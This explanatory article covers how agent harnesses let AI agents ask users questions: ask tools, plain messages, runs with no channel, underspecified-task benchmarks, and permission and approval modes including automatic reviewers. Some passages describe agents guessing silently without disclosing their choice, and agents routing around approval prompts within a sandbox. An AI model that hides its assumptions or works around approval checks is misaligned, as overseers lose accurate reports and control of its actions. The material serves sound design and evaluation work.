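# Ask-user tools and question channels in autonomous agent harnesses

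## Agents, harnesses and tasks that leave something out

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools such as a command line, a file editor or a web search. The model only reads and produces text. A separate program, the harness (sometimes called a scaffold), assembles what the model reads, executes the tools the model calls, and determines when the run ends. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are both harnesses for programming work. A harness can run more than one model, and the same model can be used in different harnesses.

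People often give agents instructions that leave something out. An agent can ask about what is missing only if it has a question channel, meaning any way to put a question to a person, or to a stand-in for one, during the run. Some harnesses give the model a special tool for asking, some rely on ordinary text, and some have no channel. Measurements of how often agents ask therefore reflect the harness as well as the model.

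### The agent loop

A tool call is a piece of model output, in a fixed format, that names a tool and supplies its arguments: a shell tool, say, with a command that lists the files in a folder. The model writes the call and stops. The harness executes it and adds the result to the context, which is the whole text the model reads before it writes again. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, a benchmark of agents working from incomplete instructions, divide the labour the same way: the model interprets information and proposes actions, while the harness assembles the context and manages the use of tools. In outline:

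```
 1  context = system instructions + tool descriptions + task
 2  repeat:
 3      reply = model(context)
 4      add reply to context
 5      if reply contains tool calls:
 6          for each call in reply:
 7              result = execute(call)
 8              add result to context
 9      else:             # PLAIN MESSAGE: text without a tool call
10          end the run   # or wait for a person, or reply automatically
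```

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for its agent software, gives an example in which a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The model runs the tests, and three fail. It reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, and runs the tests again. This time all three pass. It then reports the fix in a sentence with no tool call, and the loop ends.

Line 9 is the branch that matters for questions. A model reports that it has finished by writing text without a tool call, which is also the most natural way for it to ask something. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this ending for OpenAI's harness and notes that the closing message "may also be a follow-up question". Codex handles both cases the same way, showing the message to the user and handing back control. This does no harm when a person is present to answer, because the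 harness then adds both messages to the context and starts the loop again. If nobody is there, the run ends with the question unanswered.

What happens at line 10 is a design choice, and GitHub's *The agent loop* documents two versions of it in a single product, the Copilot command-line agent. In interactive mode, the loop stops and the program signals that it is ready for the next message. GitHub calls this signal mechanical, meaning that it shows only that the loop ended, whatever the state of the task. In autopilot mode, which is for unattended work, the harness expects the model to call a tool that marks the task as complete. If the model stops without calling it, the harness inserts a message in the user's place, telling the model that it has not finished, must keep working, and should settle open questions by making decisions. A model that stops to ask "Which file should I use?" is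 therefore told to decide for itself in autopilot mode, whereas in interactive mode the user can answer.

A question the model asks through an ask tool is an ordinary tool call. The answer comes back as the tool's result at line 8 and the model continues from there, so the question never reaches line 9.

The word "turn" is used in two senses. For Bolin, a turn runs from the user's input to the agent's closing message and may contain hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic and GitHub use it for a single model call and the tool executions that follow, so the repair of the failing tests took four turns by their count and one by Bolin's. Limits on an agent's turns usually use the narrower sense. A limit on turns, spending or time can also end the loop, sometimes before the agent has finished or asked the user a question.

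### Runs and graders

A run is one attempt at a task, from the first prompt to the point where the harness stops. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a trial and distinguishes its transcript from its outcome. The transcript is the complete record of messages, tool calls, results, and the model's reasoning where the harness keeps it. The outcome is the state of the world afterwards. For example, an agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

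A grader scores a run. It can be code, another language model or a person, and it can use the transcript, the outcome or both. A grader that only compares the final files with a reference can't distinguish an agent that stopped to ask a question from one that crashed. Because a model's output varies between attempts, testers usually run each task several times and report a rate.

A second program, the evaluation harness, hands out the tasks, starts the runs and collects the grades. "Harness" on its own normally means the agent's harness. According to the Anthropic guide, a test of "an agent" tests the harness and the model together. This is easy to forget when results are listed by model name.

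### Tasks that leave something out

An underspecified task is one whose instructions omit, or leave open, something that decides whether the result is right. Here is an invented example. A manager asks an agent to write a report of last quarter's sales by region. The folder holds three sales files. The first ignores returned goods. The second deducts them in the quarter in which they came back, and the third deducts them from the quarter in which the shop originally sold them. Nothing in the request or the folder says which one to use. For the two largest regions the files give these figures, in thousands of euros:

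| File | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Returns ignored | 500 | 480 |
| Returns deducted when they came back | 440 | 460 |
| Returns deducted from the original sale | 465 | 470 |

North has the highest sales in the first file and South in the other two. All three ways of counting sales are reasonable, and skill with spreadsheets won't help an agent work out which one the manager meant.

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built around interaction with a user, defines a task as four items, (I, S₀, E, K). I is the instruction, S₀ is the initial state of the environment, E is the function that evaluates the result, and K is the knowledge that only the user holds and that the agent must get by interacting with the user. K is empty in a task fit for unattended work, because I and S₀ together contain everything necessary. In the sales task, K has one element, the manager's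 preferred treatment of returns. The fully specified version, which researchers use for comparison, moves that element into the instruction.

It could also move into the environment. If the folder held a note saying that management reports use the second file, the task would be complete even though the manager's request was unchanged. So an agent often cannot tell from the request alone whether something is missing, and has to start working to find out. Chen and colleagues stress this point with the example of a user who wants to return "the shirt I bought last week", where the agent discovers several shirts in the order history. Asking the manager a question before opening the folder may waste the manager's time. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, a study of agents that write research reports, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) also argue for separating uncertainty that further searching can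 resolve from information that has to come from the user.

Information in a request is ambiguous when the instructions support several reasonable readings, and missing when they leave out a key requirement. Huang and colleagues apply both kinds of gap to a task's goal, context and constraints, which gives six incomplete variants of each task. In one task, the agent must report the number of lines in a file. The request becomes "a suitable summary" of the file when the goal is ambiguous, and only names the file when the goal is missing. Another task resembles the sales task above and has a policy that excludes returns. Its full request tells the agent to use only the authoritative source, but the weakened versions omit that instruction.

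The three sales files are a case of ambiguity. "Sales" has three readings, each with its own file, so the agent can see its options and can always produce something plausible. Missing information can be more obvious, as when a request names no deliverable, or it can be invisible. Suppose the folder held only the first file and the company had an unwritten rule that reports deduct returns. The agent would use that file and produce a wrong report without seeing any sign that it had a choice to make. Nobody can fairly expect the agent to ask a question in that case, but a grader that checks the rule will still mark the run as a failure.

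Usage is not uniform. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, a method for turning complete tasks into incomplete ones, keep the word "underspecification" for missing information and call the other form semantic ambiguity. Their method also makes clear that gaps differ in weight. A language model rates each piece of information in a task for criticality (would the task fail without it?) and guessability (could an agent infer it?), each at 0, 0.5 or 1, and the priority of removing that piece is

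priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

The treatment of returns would score 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. The report's file format would score 0, whatever its criticality, if every earlier report in the folder is a PDF. Pu and colleagues then check the ratings by running agents on the shortened task several times. A gap is outcome-critical if every run fails, divergent if some runs succeed and the end states vary, and benign if the agents reliably fill it in. They set aside cases where the cut produces a different but complete task. For example, if "find all users between 18 and 34" becomes "find all users", an agent that returns everyone has followed the instruction correctly.

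### Clarification questions and their look-alikes

A clarification question is a request for information that the agent needs to understand what is wanted. Both "Which of the three files should the report use?" and "Please tell me how to treat returns" qualify, although the second has no question mark. Huang and colleagues count any explicit request to the user or controller, including requests for permission, even if no answer follows or the agent continues anyway. Chen and colleagues treat permission requests separately, because an agent asking for approval has already identified the action and only needs permission to take it.

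When agents check their own work, they can seem to be asking the user a question. The transcript may contain the sentence "Do the regional figures add up to the company total?", followed by a calculation. The agent is addressing itself, and the answer is in the files. Huang and colleagues exclude such self-checks, along with private reasoning and rhetorical questions. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a taxonomy of how agents go about everyday tasks, also lists checking a result separately from handling missing information.

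Stating an assumption and carrying on is closer to asking a question, because the agent has noticed the gap. An agent that writes "I have used the file that deducts returns when they came back" informs the manager but requests nothing. Wen and colleagues sort agents' responses into Ask, Assume and Unaware, and this kind of response belongs under Assume.

A list of open questions in the final report is the hardest look-alike to separate from a clarification question. The agent picks the first file, writes the whole report, and ends with "Should returns be deducted? I can revise the figures." This is worded like a clarification question, and the manager may well answer it, but the report is already written, so an answer can only affect a later revision. Song and colleagues label an agent that asks and waits differently from one that delivers an answer resting on the missing information while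 asking for it. The classifier that Wen and colleagues use checks for a question "before or instead of" a full answer. Huang and colleagues exclude optional follow-ups unrelated to the task, so the closing question about returns could count as clarification under their criteria.

### Three courses and what they leave behind

The agent with the three sales files can ask, state an assumption, or guess silently. What each course leaves behind depends on where one looks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, separate the reports that an agent addresses to its user from the full record of its execution, and the distinction fits here:

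| Course | Full record of the run | What the manager reads |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The three files opened, the question, then the answer and a report based on it; with no answer, perhaps nothing after the question | The question, and later a report on the right basis |
| State an assumption | The three files opened and a choice made | A report, with a sentence naming the file and the treatment of returns |
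| Guess silently | One file opened, or all three, and possibly some reasoning about the choice | A report with regional figures and no mention of returns |

An agent that guesses silently may have opened the first file it found and never learned that the others disagreed, or it may have compared all three and chosen one without mentioning it. The manager sees the same page of figures either way. Only the full record can distinguish these cases, and only if it shows which files the agent read or how it reasoned. A grader that looks only at the outcome also can't tell a lucky guess from the work of an agent that had identified which file the manager wanted. If the manager wanted the second file and the agent picks at random, a third of silent guesses will pass.

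Asking is not always the right choice. Pu and colleagues point out that a question interrupts a person and holds up the work until the answer arrives, and that too many questions erode the person's trust. Their ideal agent asks when the expected value of the information outweighs these drawbacks. If a wrong sales report means an hour of rework, picking one of the three files at random wastes forty minutes on average, because two of the three choices are wrong. A question that takes the manager five minutes is then worth asking. If the files differed by only a few euros, it would be better for the agent to choose one and state its assumption.

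Whether an agent should ask also depends on whether anyone can answer, so the harness matters a great deal when judging the model. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a guide for developers, lists asking a clarifying question instead of guessing among the behaviours worth testing. Suppose the same model, with identical weights, is given the sales task in three harnesses. In a harness with no question channel, it picks a file and writes the report, and an observer who sees only the result will call it reckless. With an ask tool and a manager to answer, it may ask one short question and get the report right. If it asks the same question in a plain message during an unattended run, the loop ends at line 10, the grader finds no report, and the model looks too timid to finish a simple job.

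## Ask tool, plain message or no channel

The manager with the three sales files could settle the report in one sentence if the agent could send a question and receive the answer. In an ask-tool design, the model can call a tool that takes a question as its argument, and the harness returns the answer as the tool's result. In a plain-message design, the model writes the question as ordinary text without a tool call, and the harness shows it to someone who can reply and adds the reply to the context. A run has no channel if the model cannot get an answer to anything it writes before the run ends.

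All three definitions depend on whether an answer can get back to the run. A model can write a question almost anywhere, including in a file, a log or its own terminal, but most of those places have no way to return an answer. The definitions describe a configuration rather than a product. Claude Code in a terminal has an ask tool and accepts plain messages, while the same program started by a script overnight may have neither.

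Developers were already trying these arrangements in 2023. AutoGPT, an open-source program that ran GPT-4 in a loop, proposed one command at a time and waited for the user to approve it or type a comment. Its continuous mode skipped this step. The early prompt listed "No user assistance" among the model's constraints, even though the user approved every command in the default mode. Later that year the developers added an `ask_user` command, which the program disabled in non-interactive runs. LangChain, a library for building agents, had a "human" tool that printed the model's question in the terminal and returned the user's reply.

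### AskUserQuestion, step by step

Claude Code's ask tool is AskUserQuestion. Anthropic documents it in a guide for developers who build their own applications on the same harness and so have to decide how a question reaches their users. In such an application the sales question takes this course:

1. The harness includes AskUserQuestion in the tool list that the model reads.
2. The model opens the three files and finds that they disagree about which region leads.
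3. The model calls AskUserQuestion with a question and a set of options.
4. The harness pauses the run and calls `canUseTool`, a function that the developer has supplied, passing it the tool's name and the question. (Programmers call such a function a callback.)
5. The developer's code shows the question to the manager, perhaps in a terminal, a web form or a dialog on a phone.
6. The manager picks an option, and the callback returns the choice to the harness.
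7. The model reads the choice as the tool's result and writes the report from the right file.

The call in step 3 has a fixed structure. For the sales task it might look like this:

```
{ "questions": [ {
    "question": "How should the report treat returned goods?",
    "header": "Returns",
    "options": [
      { "label": "Ignore them",      "description": "North leads, 500 to 480" },
      { "label": "Deduct on return", "description": "South leads, 460 to 440" },
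      { "label": "Deduct from sale", "description": "South leads, 470 to 465" }
    ],
    "multiSelect": false
} ] }
```

The callback sends back the original questions together with an answers object. That object uses the full text of each question as the key and the label of the chosen option as the value:

```
"answers": { "How should the report treat returned goods?": "Deduct on return" }
```

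One call can carry one to four questions, each with two to four options, and Anthropic caps the short header at 12 characters. Setting `multiSelect` to true lets the user pick several options. The manager can also type an answer that isn't on the list. Claude Code's terminal has an "Other" row for this, as well as a notes field. Developers of other applications have to add such a row and return the typed text as the value. If the manager closes the question and types a general remark, the application can pass it to the model as a remark rather than a choice.

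The callback can stay pending indefinitely. If the manager may take longer to answer than the process can reasonably keep running, the developer can have the harness defer the call, exit, and resume later from the saved session. In the terminal, according to Anthropic's tools reference, a question stays open until someone answers it, unless the user has set a timeout.

Developers can remove the ask tool by accident. AskUserQuestion is available by default, but a developer who passes an explicit list of permitted tools has to include it. Anthropic's example of a read-only agent lists only Read, Glob and Grep, which open and search files, so that agent can't call AskUserQuestion. A researcher who gives two agents the same short list to make a comparison fair could remove the ask tool from both. Subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a job, don't get the tool.

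Anthropic notes that clarifying questions are especially common in plan mode, where the model explores the code and proposes a plan before it changes anything. This is largely because an answer is easiest to act on before any work depends on it, and a person who has just chosen to review a plan is probably still at the keyboard. The same model with the same tool can therefore behave differently in plan mode and outside it.

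### The counterparts in other harnesses

Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, has a similar tool named `ask_user`. According to Gemini CLI's *Ask User Tool*, each call holds one to four questions, and each question can be a choice among two to four options, a free text field or a yes/no confirmation. The run pauses until the user answers or dismisses the dialog, and the model receives the answers as JSON, indexed by question position. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* introduced the tool together with plan mode, as a way for the agent to pause its research and ask questions, but the tool's reference page lists no restriction to plan mode. In January, GitHub (2026) also announced an `ask_user` tool as part of plan mode in Copilot's command-line agent.

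OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, has an ask-user tool called `question` that pauses the run and offers the user choices. According to OpenCode's *Tools*, the user can always give a free-form answer. The client, the program through which the user talks to the agent, must support the interactive form. Dismissing the form cancels the question.

Codex's ask tool, `request_user_input`, halts the turn until the user replies. A commit by Charley Cunningham, preserved in a copy of the Codex source called *Agent IDE*, documented the tool as "Plan-only" and had the prompt for Default mode, the ordinary working mode, state that it was unavailable. The notes for version 0.106.0, released on 26 February 2026 and reproduced in changelogs-info's *codex cli* (2026), list the tool as enabled in Default mode as well. But *Let a Codex skill raise a modal*, a post on OpenAI's forum, reports that in the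 later version 0.133.0 the dialog still appeared only in Plan mode. The setting that would have enabled it elsewhere was off and still "under development". The February release probably added the ability behind that setting. Anyone who measured how often Codex used its ask tool in the first half of 2026 would need to report the version, mode and setting along with the model.

In September 2026 OpenAI added a non-blocking question tool to Codex. According to Vaughan (2026) in *Codex CLI v0.153.0-alpha.3 & alpha.4*, a post that tracks changes to the Codex source, the model sends one or more questions, optionally with suggested answers. The harness immediately confirms that it has accepted them, and the model goes on working. When the user replies, the harness adds the answer to a later turn. Only the main agent gets this tool. Vaughan (2026), in *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154*,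 uses the older name, `request_user_input`, for the non-blocking tool, whereas OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6.2* uses `request_user_input_async`. The tool fits the definition of an ask tool only loosely, because its result is just a receipt and the answer comes separately.

| Harness | Tool | Form of the answer | Does the run wait? | Where the model has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `AskUserQuestion` | 2–4 options, or typed text | Yes | Main session; absent from subagents and from tool lists that omit it |
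| Codex | `request_user_input` | Structured choices | Yes | Plan mode; Default mode depending on version and setting |
| Codex | `request_user_input_async` | Suggested answers, or typed text | No | Main agent only |
| Gemini CLI | `ask_user` | 2–4 options, typed text, or yes/no | Yes | No stated limit to a mode |
| OpenCode | `question` | Options, or typed text | Yes | Clients that support the form |

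The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting a harness to outside programs, called servers, that supply tools. A server's request for information from the user is called an elicitation. The specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires the client to declare in advance whether it can show a form, open a web address, or both, and forbids servers to send a kind of request that the client hasn't declared. Servers used to send these requests while handling a tool call. Under the version of 28 July 2026, the server instead returns a result that lists what it still needs, along with a token for keeping its place, and the client collects the answer and makes the call again. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* calls this a breaking change, so servers that still use the old pattern can't reach the user through a client that follows only the new one.

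With elicitation, the question comes from the tool's own code. Suppose the manager's company keeps its figures behind an MCP server with a tool for regional sales, and the server's programmers require the user to choose how returns are treated. The model calls the tool, the server requests a form, the manager picks "Deduct on return", and the model receives the right numbers for the report. The model may not receive any record that a question was asked, and a count of questions in its output would miss this one.

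The Agent Client Protocol, a separate standard for how an agent connects to the program its user sees, adopts MCP's elicitation but lets the agent itself ask the questions. Docker uses elicitation as one of several outlets for an ordinary ask tool. According to Docker's *User Prompt Tool*, the same call opens a dialog in the terminal interface, returns an elicitation request when another program is in charge, and, when the agent runs as a single command, prints a prompt and reads the reply from standard input (the text stream a command-line program receives). If a script started that command and feeds it no input, the prompt gets no answer.

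### Text without a tool call

Now suppose the model opens the three files, writes "Which of these should the report use?" and stops. The harness has no tool call to execute, so it can hand the turn to a user, reject the text as an error, or end the run.

In an interactive session, the model can ask its question in a plain message and end its turn, and the user can reply "the second one". This is the simplest channel for the model because it needs no tool or special format, but the user can easily miss the question. The forum post about Codex gives the example of a test that expects an order total of $42 when the code now produces $46.20. Either the code is broken or the test is out of date, and only the user knows which. According to the post, a question in chat is something "you scroll past and answer with a vague half-sentence". The post requests a dialog instead, so that the workflow can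 branch on a definite choice.

How readily a model stops like this also depends on the prompt. OpenAI warns developers that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. For work that can go ahead unsupervised, the guide offers a prompt that limits stopping to four situations: a significant change in the task's scope, a concrete block, a decision the user has to make, and a destructive or irreversible action. The sales question is arguably a decision the user has to make, but the prompt also tells the model to make "routine" decisions itself and flag its assumptions, and a model could reasonably treat the choice of file as routine.

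Several research harnesses treat text without a command as a mistake. SWE-agent, a harness for repairing bugs in code repositories, requires an action in every reply. When it finds none, it sends the model a message explaining the required format and asks again. After repeated failures, it stops the run and tries to submit whatever changes exist. The original version of the smaller mini-SWE-agent expects exactly one shell command per reply and answers anything else with a reminder of the format. If a model asked the sales question in either harness, it would get a reminder to issue a command but no answer about returns, so its obvious next step would be to choose a file.

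Terminus 2, the agent for the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, expects a structured reply with fields for analysis, a plan, the keystrokes to send and a flag for whether the task is complete. A bare question fails to parse, and the harness reports the parsing error to the model. A question inside the plan field parses, but no person reads it. Under mini-SWE-agent, the model can issue a shell command that prints "Which file should I use?", but the shell just returns the same sentence to the model.

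In one-off, scripted use, a question usually ends the run. Claude Code's `-p` flag runs the agent without an interactive interface and, according to Anthropic, prints the final result. The Codex equivalent is `codex exec`. *Non-interactive mode*, a copy of its documentation, explains that only the agent's last message goes to standard output, so that another program can use it without filtering. If the last message is the sales question, the next program receives a question where it expected a report. Claude Code's example JSON output for a completed run has the subtype "success" and an error flag set to false. A question asked without a tool call also ends the loop normally, so a script that checks only those fields will probably record it as a success.

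Such an ending isn't always final. Claude Code prints a session identifier with the result, and a person or program can use it to resume the conversation with an answer. For example, a company's overnight script could send unfinished reports to a manager, collect replies in the morning and resume the sessions, which would give the model a slow question channel. If a test harness runs the same command and grades the folder as soon as the process exits, the model has no channel. Harnesses can also continue with an automatic reply, as GitHub's autopilot mode does when it tells the model to decide for itself.

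### Three ways to have no channel

An agent may get no answers because it has no ask tool, because it has been told not to ask, or because its ask tool reaches no one. A silent guess means something different in each case.

The ask tool is sometimes withheld deliberately. According to OpenClaw's *Ask user*, the tool is available only in the agent's main session, and Vaughan describes Codex sessions without a terminal in which the server removes it. The tool's absence doesn't show whether a plain message would reach a user, and the model often has no way to tell. Vaughan reports that Codex's guidance for GPT-6 Astra told the model to ask questions through the non-blocking tool, and that developers later had to make this guidance conditional on the tool being in the list. Without the tool, the model now asks in the ordinary blocking way, which may end the run if the session has no user.

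An agent can be told in its prompt not to ask questions even when it has a channel for asking them. The coding agent vtcode has a non-interactive mode whose prompt includes "Do not request additional user input, confirmations, or allowances". For evaluating GPT-5.3 Codex, OpenAI recommends more autonomy or a prompt for a "non-interactive" mode, but concedes that "in actual usage more clarification may be desirable". If the manager is watching the terminal, a model that asks despite the prompt would still get an answer. An agent that guesses silently under such a prompt is following instructions, so its silence is weak evidence about what it would do without them.

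A tool that reaches no one is the most misleading of the three for the model. The tool list still includes instructions, such as those in LangChain's *ASK_USER_TOOL_DESCRIPTION*, to use the tool when the model needs clarification or input before proceeding. The model follows them, but its question reaches no one. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* describes a Codex setting that lets the user either allow MCP elicitation prompts to appear or have them rejected automatically. With automatic rejection, the client may support forms, but none reach the person. A dialog left open on an unattended screen has the same effect and also stalls the run. In both cases asking was sensible, since nothing in the context showed that the question would fail.

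The sales agent's view of the three cases looks like this:

| Situation | What the model can see | What happens if it tries to ask |
|---|---|---|
| No ask tool, and no reader for plain messages | A tool list without an ask tool | The question ends the run or comes back as an error |
| Instruction not to ask | A sentence forbidding questions | Depends on whether a channel exists underneath |
| Ask tool that reaches no one | A tool described as reaching the user | A rejection, an automatic reply or an endless wait |

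### Cases at the edge

Some benchmarks include simulated colleagues. In TheAgentCompany, a 2024 benchmark set in an invented software firm, agents can send chat messages to co-workers played by language models. This chat tool is a question channel because a reply can come back during the run. It isn't quite an ask tool, since sending a message returns only a confirmation and the agent has to check for the reply. The kind of question being asked depends on what the colleague knows. An agent that writes to someone standing in for the manager is asking for information that only its user holds. If it writes to an accountant who knows that management reports use the second file, the missing fact was already in the environment, and messaging the accountant resembles opening a note in the folder.

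Subagents raise a similar problem. A Claude Code subagent has no AskUserQuestion, and the main agent sees only its final result, but that result can end with a question such as "Which file should I use?" The main agent acts as the subagent's user, because it wrote the instructions. In OpenCode, the main agent receives an identifier for the subagent's session and can use it to continue the same conversation. The two agents can therefore exchange plain messages without the manager. The main agent may know the answer, ask the manager through its own tool, or guess.

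A question in a code comment is not a channel under the definitions above. Suppose the agent writes a script to build the sales report and adds "TODO: confirm whether to deduct returns". The script still has to use one of the three files, so the agent has made its choice and left a note about it, which is closer to stating an assumption. Vaughan mentions this habit as a stopgap in Codex, where an agent without a better route might put its question in a comment "that the user may never read in time". In the same post, Vaughan suggests making the habit a rule for automated runs, with the agent applying the most conservative interpretation and marking the decision with a TODO. The comment can start a new exchange if the manager reads it next week and opens another session, but the first report will have gone out by then.

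Whether a question in the agent's final report can get an answer depends on the harness. In an interactive session, the question is a plain message that the user can reply to, though the agent asked it only after committing to a file. In a scripted run, the question is the last thing the process prints, so the agent can't receive a reply.

Questions in running commentary are easier to overlook. If a model writes a question and calls a tool in the same reply, the harness runs the call and continues the loop without waiting for an answer. For example, a model might ask "Should I deduct returns?" and open the first file in the same reply. A manager watching the screen might interrupt, but one who arrives later probably won't see the question. In its suggested prompt for GPT-6.2, OpenAI reminds the model that the interface collapses earlier commentary once the final answer appears.

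### What asking costs the model

An ask tool suits some questions better than others. The sales question fits well because the model has found three files and can offer them as options. The manager can choose in a second, and the model gets back a label it wrote itself, so it has nothing to interpret. The tool is awkward in the version of the task where the folder holds one file and the company has an unwritten rule about returns. A model that suspects something is missing has to invent at least two options to use AskUserQuestion, and the right one may not be among them. The manager can then give the right answer only if the application offers free text. Gemini CLI's text questions avoid this problem because they don't require options.

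A form also leaves less room for background than a plain message. In Gemini CLI, option labels should be one to five words with a brief explanation, and headers at most 16 characters. That suits "which database?" better than a question that needs context. Suppose deducting returns from the original sale would contradict figures the company published in the spring. The model can explain this in a paragraph of a plain message and quote the figures, but in a form it has to fit the explanation into the question text or an option's description, and it may leave it out.

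A plain message needs no special formatting, but it stops all the model's work. The model can't write "Which file?" as its whole reply and also get on with the charts. If the harness also treats silence after text as completion, the question may be mistaken for a finished job. An ask tool removes that risk because the call is unmistakably a question.

Prompts and tool descriptions also require the agent to look for an answer before asking. OpenClaw reserves its tool for decisions that belong to the user and excludes anything the agent can derive from the request, the code or a sensible default. An early version of Codex's *Plan mode prompt* told the model not to ask what it could find out from the repository. Under rules like these, the sales agent has to search the folder before it asks.

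Blocking adds to the time a task takes. Suppose the sales report has 20 minutes of work that doesn't depend on how returns are treated, such as the layout and the staffing section, and 10 minutes that does, and the agent asks about returns at the start.

| Design | Manager answers after 15 minutes | Manager answers after 50 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain message, or an ask tool that blocks | Report ready at 45 minutes | Report ready at 80 minutes |
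| Ask tool that doesn't block | Report ready at 30 minutes | Report ready at 60 minutes |
| No channel, random choice of file | Report ready at 30 minutes, wrong two times in three | The same |

If the manager answers quickly, the non-blocking tool produces the correct report as soon as guessing would have produced a report, correct or not. The saving disappears if nearly all the work depends on the answer, and Vaughan advises using the blocking tool when the entire next step depends on the decision. A non-blocking question also makes the agent more likely to proceed on a provisional answer. If it builds the regional tables from the first file while it waits, the draft is already finished when the manager answers at minute 50, and someone has to notice that the tables need redoing. In Codex, the manager can also skip the question, and then the agent receives no reply.

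## Asking for approval and reporting that a task cannot be done

Suppose the manager answers the question about returns and the agent builds the sales report from the second file. Last week's version is still on the company's shared drive, so the agent writes "May I replace the old report?" and waits. This is an approval request, in which the agent has already chosen an action and asks permission to carry it out. Suppose instead that the second file has no figures for South, and the agent writes "I can't report sales for South, because the file doesn't contain them". This is an infeasibility report, a statement that the task is impossible as stated.

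An agent can send approval requests and infeasibility reports through the same channels as clarification questions, so a count of its messages to the user will include all three. They need different replies. A clarification question needs a fact ("deduct returns when they came back"), an approval request needs a yes or a no, and an infeasibility report may need a new goal, such as leaving South out, or no reply at all.

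### Prompts that the harness raises

The harness can also interrupt the manager without a request from the model. When the model calls certain tools, the harness's rules require it to show the manager a permission prompt, regardless of how the model assesses the risk. This is a dialog requesting approval, and the call goes ahead only if the manager agrees. According to Anthropic, Claude Code enforces its permission rules itself, and instructions in the model's prompt affect only what the model tries to do.

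To write a request such as "May I replace the old report?", the model had to recognise that overwriting a shared file might matter to someone. The request is therefore evidence of caution in the model, whereas a permission prompt mostly reflects the harness's settings.

In Claude Code, a tool call goes through up to six checks, which Anthropic lists in this order:

1. Hooks, which are programs that a developer attaches to the harness, can deny the call.
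2. Deny rules block any call that matches them.
3. Ask rules send any matching call to the user for confirmation.
4. The permission mode approves some of the remaining calls and passes others on.
5. Allow rules approve any call that matches them. Harmless calls, such as reading a file in the working directory, also go through here.
6. Whatever is left goes to `canUseTool`, the callback that also receives the agent's questions.

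The permission mode usually makes the largest difference to how many prompts a person sees. Anthropic documents six modes:

| Mode | A command or edit that would need approval in Manual mode | A call to AskUserQuestion |
|---|---|---|
| Manual (`default` in the settings) | The user gets a prompt | Reaches the user |
| `acceptEdits` | File edits and common file commands in the working directory run; other calls raise a prompt | Reaches the user |
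| `plan` | Edits to the source wait until the user approves the plan | Reaches the user |
| `auto` | A second model, the classifier, allows or blocks it | Reaches the user, but the harness nudges the model to keep working |
| `dontAsk` | Claude Code denies it unless a rule or hook allows it | Claude Code denies it |
| `bypassPermissions` | It runs, with a few exceptions such as deleting the home directory | Reaches the user |

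The last column differs from the middle one because AskUserQuestion leaves the sequence at step 3, so a user who turns off nearly every safety prompt with `bypassPermissions` can still get a question about returns. In `dontAsk` mode, which suits automated pipelines, the same question fails even if the developer has listed the tool as allowed.

From version 2.1.283, interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in `auto` mode on every plan, whereas earlier versions did this only on some plans. Scripted runs start in Manual mode from version 2.1.302. In an interactive session, Manual mode prompts the user for approval, often many times. Nobody is there to see a prompt in a scripted run, so Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has supplied a rule, a hook or a callback to approve it.

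Even the modes with few prompts sometimes ask the user for approval. If the classifier in `auto` mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code starts prompting the user again. In an unattended run with no way to prompt, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on. When the agent tries to delete a critical directory in `auto` or `bypassPermissions` mode, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown, and Claude Code refuses the command if nobody answers in time.

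### Sandbox and approval policy in Codex

Codex separates two settings that Claude Code's modes partly combine. According to the May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox mode limits what the model's commands can technically do, such as which folders they can write to, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop for permission. With the policy `untrusted`, Codex prompts before any command outside a trusted set. With `on-request`, it works freely inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it. With `never`, it doesn't stop for approval and does what it can within the sandbox. A granular policy keeps some kinds of prompt and automatically rejects the others.

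Another setting, `approvals_reviewer`, determines who answers approval requests. By default, the user does. With `auto_review`, eligible requests go to a separate agent that allows or refuses the action. The default preset for a folder under version control lets the agent write in the workspace without asking, but requires approval to edit files elsewhere or access the network.

The line between an automatic prompt and a request the agent chooses to make is less sharp here than in Claude Code's Manual mode. A rule sets the sandbox boundary, but an agent that reaches it can either request permission to cross or look for another way to do the job inside the sandbox. An agent that often looks for another way will make fewer requests under the same policy.

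*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of the approval setting with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the 720 and refused 7. After those refusals, the agent continued by a safer route in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. Manual approval would therefore have caused 240 times as many interruptions for the same actions.

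### What a mixed log shows

In an application built on Claude Code, permission prompts and clarifying questions arrive at the same callback. Anthropic tells developers to distinguish them by the tool's name, which is `AskUserQuestion` for a question and something like `Bash` or `Write` for an action that needs approval. A developer who records every callback as "agent consulted the user" will mix questions with approval requests.

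Suppose the sales agent runs a script to add up the regions, installs a charting library, and saves the report in its working folder. It also asks one question about returns. Assume that it behaves identically in every mode, that no rules approve anything in advance, and that the classifier in `auto` mode approves everything. The manager then sees:

| Mode | Permission prompts | Questions | Total in a mixed log |
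|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| `acceptEdits` | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| `auto` | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `bypassPermissions` | 0 | 1 | 1 |

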